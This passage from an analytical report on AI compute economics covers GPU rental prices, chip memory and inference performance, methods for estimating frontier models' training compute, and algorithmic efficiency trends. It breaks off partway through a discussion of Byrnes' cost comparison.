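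EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" rental prices for the end of November. These are a different measure from the prices of completed rentals, so the dollar figures below are not all directly comparable.

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Measure | Hourly price or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | November | Median asking price | $1.94 |
| H100 | Mid-September | Completed rentals | $2.62 |
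| H100 | 16 October | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
| H200 | Week to 28 November | Implied price | Up on the week |
| B200 | May to November | Spot price | Up 28% |
| B200 | 28 November | Implied price | $9.52 |
| B300 | 28 November | Implied price | $10.85 |

Weekly prices are noisy. In the last week of that table, the B200's price rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%, which cut the B300's premium over the B200 from about 27% to 14%. The H100's price was also recovering from a low. SemiAnalysis' composite price was nearly 40% higher in the last quarter of 2024 than in 2026.

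Even so, the rent increases were large compared with the hardware trend. If computation per dollar improves by 49% a year, a buyer gets 22% more for the same money after six months. The B200's spot price rose by more than 22% in six months.

### How an old chip can become more expensive

Owners charge what customers will pay, whatever the chip originally cost, and customers compare that rent with the rent on a better chip. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 and costs a large hyperscaler about $1.86 an hour to own. If anyone could rent one at that price, an hour on an H100 would be worth no more than $1.86 ÷ 2.5, or $0.74. Doubling the GB200's rent to cover idle hours and profit would raise that limit to $1.49. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 because they could not get enough of the newer chips at close to cost.

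When newer chips are scarce, rising rents for them also raise the rents of older chips. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. If a B200 rents for $9.52, a customer who cares only about arithmetic does better with an H100 at any rent below about $4.20. The H100's rent can therefore rise even though the chip is no more useful than before and each new generation costs less per operation to own.

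The shortage came mainly from demand. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Newly added computing capacity was also growing, by about 2.5 times a year according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of the extra demand came from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. According to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, agents had come to account for most of the work of running models for customers, and in April 2026 enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT.

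The cost of memory also kept new chips expensive. AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI found that this memory made up 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 and 63% by the end of 2025. Its cost relative to the other components rose by more than half over those two years. When new chips cost more to make, owners of existing chips face less competition.

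Contract prices suggest that buyers and sellers expected the squeeze to ease. The B200's spot price rose 28%, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22% and that of a 24-month contract rose 14%. If both contracts cost the same per hour in May, these increases imply that the hourly price for the second year of the longer contract rose only about 6%.

### Why FLOP per dollar is an incomplete measure

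According to the think tank IFP, the H100 and H200 contain the same processor and differ only in their memory. The H200 is considerably better at running models, but comparing the chips by FLOP misses this because both do the same number of operations per second. The memory figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
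|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 180 | 8 | about 4,500 |

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, a chip must read every parameter from memory and do about two operations with each. On an H100, reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Reading the parameters takes 15 milliseconds on an H200 and 9 milliseconds on a B200.

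Operators work around this by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results, called the *KV cache*, for the text each user has already sent. The H100 has 10 gigabytes left for these caches and the H200 has 71, so the H200 can serve about seven times as many users of this model before it runs out of memory, even though both chips have the same arithmetic speed.

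Serving AI agents takes more memory than serving people. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the results of each step make the text longer, the model's own replies are often only a few hundred tokens, and the same opening text is repeated every turn. If the cache of that text no longer fits in memory, the chip has to process the text again. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300 chips. When the caches had to fit in the chips' own memory, 60% of the work of reading input repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold on the same processors.

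The largest models have to be spread over many chips, so the links between chips matter. Nvidia sells nearly the same Blackwell processor in groups of eight and in racks of 72. Nexithon Technologies cites an Epoch AI estimate that a chip in a rack of 72 can do 1.9 times as much agent work as one in a group of eight.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which combines FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips into one number. On this index, a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on agent work, though it does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.9 times as much per hour to own as an H100. A dollar spent on a GB300 therefore buys about 1.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on an H100, but about 13 times as much agent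 work.

The index comes from a model of how chips perform, and a factor of 25 depends on the tasks Epoch AI chose, but direct measurements point the same way. The GB300's specifications implied at most 1.25 times the GB200's performance per dollar, but SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300 rack's extra memory let it divide up the model in a way that did not fit on the GB200 rack.

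Across all the chips in use, the difference is smaller but still large. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6× while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Capacity for agent work per unit of compute therefore rose by nearly 80%.

The cost of running a model also depends on how long the user is willing to wait, so there is no single figure for it. Nexithon Technologies gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, the successor to Blackwell. Serving five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 a second and typically waited several seconds for the first token. Someone running an agent overnight can accept that delay and pay far less per token than someone in conversation.

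FLOP remain the natural unit for the training requirement in the compute gap, since developers record training runs that way. But the cost of operating a dangerous system once it exists has been falling much faster than the price per FLOP. Better memory also makes part of training cheaper, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference.

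### What could change the rate by 2030

If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much computation in late 2030 as in late 2025. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval give 4.7 and 12.6 times, and the older rate for 470 GPUs gives 4.1. The highest of these estimates is about three times the lowest.

Shorter number formats could add to that for a while. Halving the bits does not by itself raise TPP, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 4-bit training gets up to four times as many operations per dollar on top of the trend, with some loss of accuracy. Little further gain is possible after that, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more remain before 1 bit, where a number can take just two values.

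Energy efficiency improves more slowly than the price of computation. Transistors used to need proportionally less power as they shrank, but this pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down years ago. In a 2019 analysis of more than 4,000 GPUs that Epoch AI cites, Sun and colleagues found that operations per watt doubled only every three to four years. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, but the cost of buildings, cooling and grid connections also rises with the power they must handle. If servers, which make up 60% of a large data centre's cost, follow the 49% trend and the other 40% improves only as fast as energy efficiency, the total cost per operation falls 4.3-fold in five years instead of 7.3-fold. That is probably too pessimistic, because some of the other costs don't depend on power and specialised AI chips may gain efficiency faster than the GPUs in Sun's data.

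Memory could keep prices high. It makes up 63% of component cost, so making every other part of the chip free would cut that cost by only 37%. Cheaper computing by 2030 therefore requires either more memory production or models that need less memory.

Competition from custom chips, by contrast, pushes the price of computation down. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 offered more than twice the average performance per dollar in Epoch AI's series but received only 5% of the spending. If their share rose to 30%, the average would rise by about a third even if no chip improved, though part of their advantage comes from counting them at what Google and Amazon paid to have them made. The shift toward custom chips has already begun. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some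 65% more than in the quarter before. Anthropic runs its models on over a million Trainium chips, as Peake notes, and Google has started selling TPUs to other companies. The investment bank Evercore ISI forecasts that those sales will reach $75 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

Competition could save buyers the most by cutting Nvidia's profit margin. An H100 server cost roughly a quarter of its selling price to manufacture, so a price war could at most cut the price to about a quarter, and only once. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have little reason to start a price war while they can sell every chip they can make.

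## Estimating how much computation frontier models use

A falling price narrows the compute gap when developers respond by buying more computation, so an analyst also needs to know how much the largest training runs use. Few developers publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the chips a company used, from the size of the model and its training data or, when the company discloses none of these, from the model's test scores. Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database by method, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains. The label matters because some estimates are accurate to within tens of percent and others could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

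### Counting chips and days

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies it to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. OpenAI didn't name the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%:

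2,500 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Utilisation is a fairly small source of error. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so a guess of 40% will usually be off by no more than a third. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported using one V100 for a week to train their medical language model but did not say which number format they used, and that omission alone could change the estimate fourfold.

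Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three 90% error bands. If the developer reported the chips, the time and the format, the estimate should be within a factor of three of the truth. An ambiguity like MedBERT's widens the band to a factor of ten, and having to guess the chips and the duration from second-hand reports widens it to a factor of 31. These factors are about 10^0.5, 10^1 and 10^1.5.

The estimate for GPT-4 has the widest error band. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 95 days and a utilisation of one-third, the formula gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's figure of about 2 × 10^25. Taken literally, the error band would run from 6 × 10^23, barely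 twice the figure for GPT-3, to 6 × 10^26. The band is this wide mostly because the leak may be wrong, and the uncertainty is far smaller if it is accurate.

### Counting parameters and tokens

If the developer has published the size of the model and of its training data, no one needs to know anything about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. The training procedure then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

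The word "active" matters because many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters might use 100 billion for any one token, so putting the full trillion into the formula would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

Epoch AI prefers this method where the data exist, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. In its worked example, the original transformer of 2017, adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the shortcut to the model's 213 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens it processed gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. Most of the excess comes from 62 million parameters in the tables that convert words into numbers, which are looked up without any arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. These tables hold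 a much smaller share of the parameters in large models, so the error is smaller.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger omission in estimates for recent models. An analyst who counts only the tokens of the original training text misses the many attempts at tasks from which the model also learned.

When both methods are possible, researchers can use each to check the other. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a report for the European Commission, discusses using agreement between the two to verify the compute that a developer declares. Outsiders seldom have enough information about the leading closed models to use even one of the methods.

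### Working backwards from test scores

With neither chips nor model size to go on, analysts can compare a model's scores on standard tests, or *benchmarks*, with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log10 C))

where C is training compute and the data determine a and b. Solving for C turns a score into an estimate:

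log10 C = (ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) − a) ÷ b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models score 50% at 10^25 FLOP and 75% at 10^26. A new model's score of 65% would then imply 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a score of 70% would imply 5.9 × 10^25. The estimates become unreliable near the top of the scale. A score of 95% implies 4.8 × 10^27 and a score of 97% implies 1.5 × 10^28, so a difference of two percentage points triples the estimate. Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise, but it doesn't help much once the best models are close to full marks on most of them.

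Better training methods cause a more systematic error. A model that needs a third of the usual compute to reach a given score will appear to have used three times as much as it did. To limit this error, Epoch AI compared the leading models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns against using the estimates to study how compute affects scores, since that would be circular.

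Epoch AI gives no separate margin of error for this method. A factor of ten either way is a reasonable working assumption, though the method is more likely to overestimate for models newer than those in the comparison. It is better suited to screening models than to estimating their computation. To find models that might have used more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, then examined those more closely.

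### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Leaked chip count and duration |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Above 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Vague public statements by xAI |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | A commentator's assumptions |
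| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.8 to 3.1 × 10^27 | Reported chip count, assumed duration |

The evidence is weaker for more recent models. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to rely largely on statements by xAI, which it describes as often vague. Transformer mentions a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but considers it dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26.

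The figure for Claude Mythos is Vladimir Nesov's estimate again, which started from an assumed cluster rather than from anything Anthropic disclosed about the run:

4 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The estimate uses the chips' peak 8-bit speed and assumes three months of training. If Anthropic trained in 16-bit, the estimate halves. If utilisation was also 20%, as in Microsoft's run, it halves again to about 3 × 10^26, which is below the figure for Grok 4. Six months of training would double the estimate. The assumed cluster is a plausible size, about a sixth of the capacity that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

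The information on GPT-6 Astra is somewhat firmer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed the number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but declined to discuss the model's architecture. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300. The article treats 100,000 as the number of server racks, which can't be right, because at 72 chips to a rack that would be 7.2 million chips, with about ten times the computing power of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

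Both Blackwell versions reach about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Running them for three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The duration is the least certain input. *GPT-6*, an outside tracking page, dates pretraining to roughly January to July 2026 but gives no evidence. Six months at 40% utilisation would give 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and three months at 20% would give 0.8 × 10^27.

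Even so, the chip count makes it likely that OpenAI has passed 10^27. At 40% utilisation the cluster would reach that total in 58 days, and at 20% in 116 days. That is earlier than some specialists expected. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

### How steady is the fivefold trend?

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI fits the trend to language models that were among the five largest when they were released, so it doesn't depend on only the largest model at any given time.

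Compute grew more slowly across the models in the table, rising 65-fold in about three years from GPT-4 to Nesov's figure for Mythos, or roughly fourfold a year. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would give 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, nearly twice the top of the range for Astra. Fourfold growth would give 2.6 × 10^27, which is inside the range. The errors in these estimates are too large to show that growth has slowed, but the estimates favour the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

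The trend is also less well measured than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth at four to five times a year and notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Part of the increase may reflect lower-precision arithmetic, since a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can record up to twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time.

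### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, but was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in where extra compute helped most.

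Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In *post-training*, developers shape it into a useful assistant and teach it to solve problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

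OpenAI could have got a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. It also requires a supply of good practice problems, which takes months to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because a company can train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller one.

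Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. He told Transformer that tying up about half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

This explanation is an inference, since OpenAI has published neither model's compute, but it led to a prediction that came true. Epoch AI argued that post-training could not remain a low-compute substitute for pretraining for long. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, after which any further increase would require more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and a year later OpenAI described Astra as its largest run.

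The largest training run may not produce the most capable model, which matters for the compute gap. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, while the largest runs kept growing. Someone tracking only record-sized training runs would have missed much of the progress in that period.

It also exposed a weakness in the definition of training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and Epoch AI has not settled whether the small model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one.

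### The final run, research and inference

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computation. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only around $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

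Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested whether this was unique to OpenAI. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each model the companies had released and converted it into dollars, using a range of plausible utilisations and rental prices.

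| Developer | Spending on research computing | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research behind those models.

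These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers debug or wait for results. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of a final run, a final run that takes 9.6% of the spending performs about 17% of the operations.

The ratio affects who can reach a dangerous capability. A developer working out new methods may need five to ten times the compute of the final run. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who already knows what works can skip many of the experiments, which brings its total compute closer to that of the final run alone. They therefore expected followers to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, so the data from three companies don't settle whether followers generally do this.

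Running finished models takes up much of the remaining capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after putting more into research the year before. Processing a token for a user takes about two FLOP per active parameter, a third of what training takes per token. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, inference has used more compute than the training run.

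These shares allow a rough check of the estimates for single models. OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of about 900,000 if growth was steady. If half of that capacity went to research, and final training runs took 9.6% of the research half, as in 2024, those runs used about 43,000 H100-equivalents for the year. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, that is a combined 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for all the models OpenAI released. So probably no single OpenAI model of 2025 reached 10^27 FLOP, which is consistent with Grok 4 holding the record at 5 × 10^26.

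### What existing hardware could do

Estimates of a company's total capacity often start from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips the company uses. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, while a GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. At 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s if all its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and estimated 1.74 million.

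The evidence for the other developers is less direct. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, a figure OpenAI had some reason to distort. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, though cheaper chips or a late surge in purchases could explain the difference. Google's and Meta's AI computation is hard to isolate because their AI laboratories share chips with cloud customers, advertising and other uses.

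The last column below shows what each fleet could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation if its user stopped all other work.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (millions) | 90% interval | One 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 9.7 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6.1 × 10^27 |
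| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3.8 × 10^27 |

The fleets have grown considerably since then. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

Developers would find it hard to use a whole fleet for one run, because the chips are in many places and training across several data centres is less efficient. A single site avoids that problem. In the same 90 days, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could perform:

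1.5 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 9.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is slightly more than the earlier estimate of 8 × 10^27 for the same site, which assumed 30% utilisation over a hundred days. It is seven times Nesov's figure for Mythos, 18 times the estimate for Grok 4 and about 460 times the figure for GPT-4. This puts the largest data centre 0.85 orders of magnitude above what Mythos probably used.

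However, SpaceXAI shares the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor were also using it in August 2026, when it had 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) states that SpaceX was training Grok 5 there, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 2 and its older neighbour. A 90-day run on a third of the chips would reach 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the high estimate for Astra. A run of the same length on all the chips, but at only 20% utilisation, would reach 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, three and a half times the figure for Mythos.

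## Adjusting for more efficient training methods

The estimates so far treat an operation performed in 2020 as equal to one performed in 2026, although developers have learned to get more from each operation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses such comparisons to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five a year.

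### Calculating effective compute

If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years:

effective compute = training compute × g^t

training requirement = original requirement ÷ g^t

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and methods became 25 times more efficient on one image-recognition test. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which means that someone using the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of that year's largest runs to match the models of 2018.

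For recent years, fivefold annual growth in training compute and a threefold annual gain in efficiency would combine to 15-fold growth a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a lower estimate. It multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10.

Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP with the methods of 2026. By 2030 the requirement would be

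10^27 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 3 times a year

10^27 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 2 times a year

The lower figure is less than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the higher one is about three times as much. At the October 2026 rental price for an H100, the run would cost about $960 million in 2026 and either $12 million or $60 million in 2030, even if hardware prices did not fall. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, which some researchers consider realistic, the requirement would drop to 10^23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. The choice of *g* can therefore matter more than any error in counting chips.

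### Measuring the rate

Hernandez and Brown trained newer image-recognition networks until they matched the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. They calculated the compute each one needed by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less. The compute needed halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year.

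Even this simple measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The rate also varied by task. The compute needed to reach a given level of machine translation performance fell 61-fold in three years.

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to model size, amount of training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. Most writers round this to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining.

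The statistical model assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval also widens to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the progress that all developers shared from each developer's own advantage. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the most efficient developer got 61 times as much from its compute as the small developers did. Models from the same developer also differed in efficiency, by a factor of 41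 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. With differences this large, comparing two individual models is a poor way to estimate the yearly rate.

Another approach is to pick a score, find the models that each set a new low for the compute used to reach it, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this approach to models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average across scores. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would show the compute needed falling by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

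### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

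Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing one network design with another. Until about 2017, developers built language models mainly from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. They then switched to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's errors fall faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. If errors fall in proportion to C^−a for the old design and C^−b for the new one, where C is training compute, then

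efficiency gain = k × C^(b/a − 1)

with k a constant. When b is larger than a, the gain rises with every increase in compute, even if nobody invents anything further.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at 2023 levels of compute, about 10^22 FLOP, an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between model size and the amount of data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

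The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which design is used for comparison. In one of their examples, a developer trains a series of transformers of the same improved design, each with more compute than the last. Efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who applies the historical rate to a requirement set in 2026 may be counting gains over a design that developers have already abandoned.

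Scale dependence also undermines the practice of multiplying efficiency by compute to get effective compute. If larger runs caused part of the efficiency gain, efficiency will improve more slowly when compute stops growing, and a group with a small budget will get less of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the simple product is the wrong model, because some better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them.

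The evidence for such a large effect is thin, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Their analysis also stops in 2023. Epoch AI points out that models have since improved a good deal in a year when training compute grew little, which better data would explain more easily than this effect would.

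### What counts as a better method

Estimates based on test scores include anything that raises a score without adding training compute, and much of that is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP, pairing public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Newer data alone cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs alone cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

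These results may not carry over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a much bigger and messier collection. New designs have often made larger runs possible without saving any operations, and small experiments can't measure that benefit.

A cost comparison by Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, shows how easily different kinds of progress get mixed together. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

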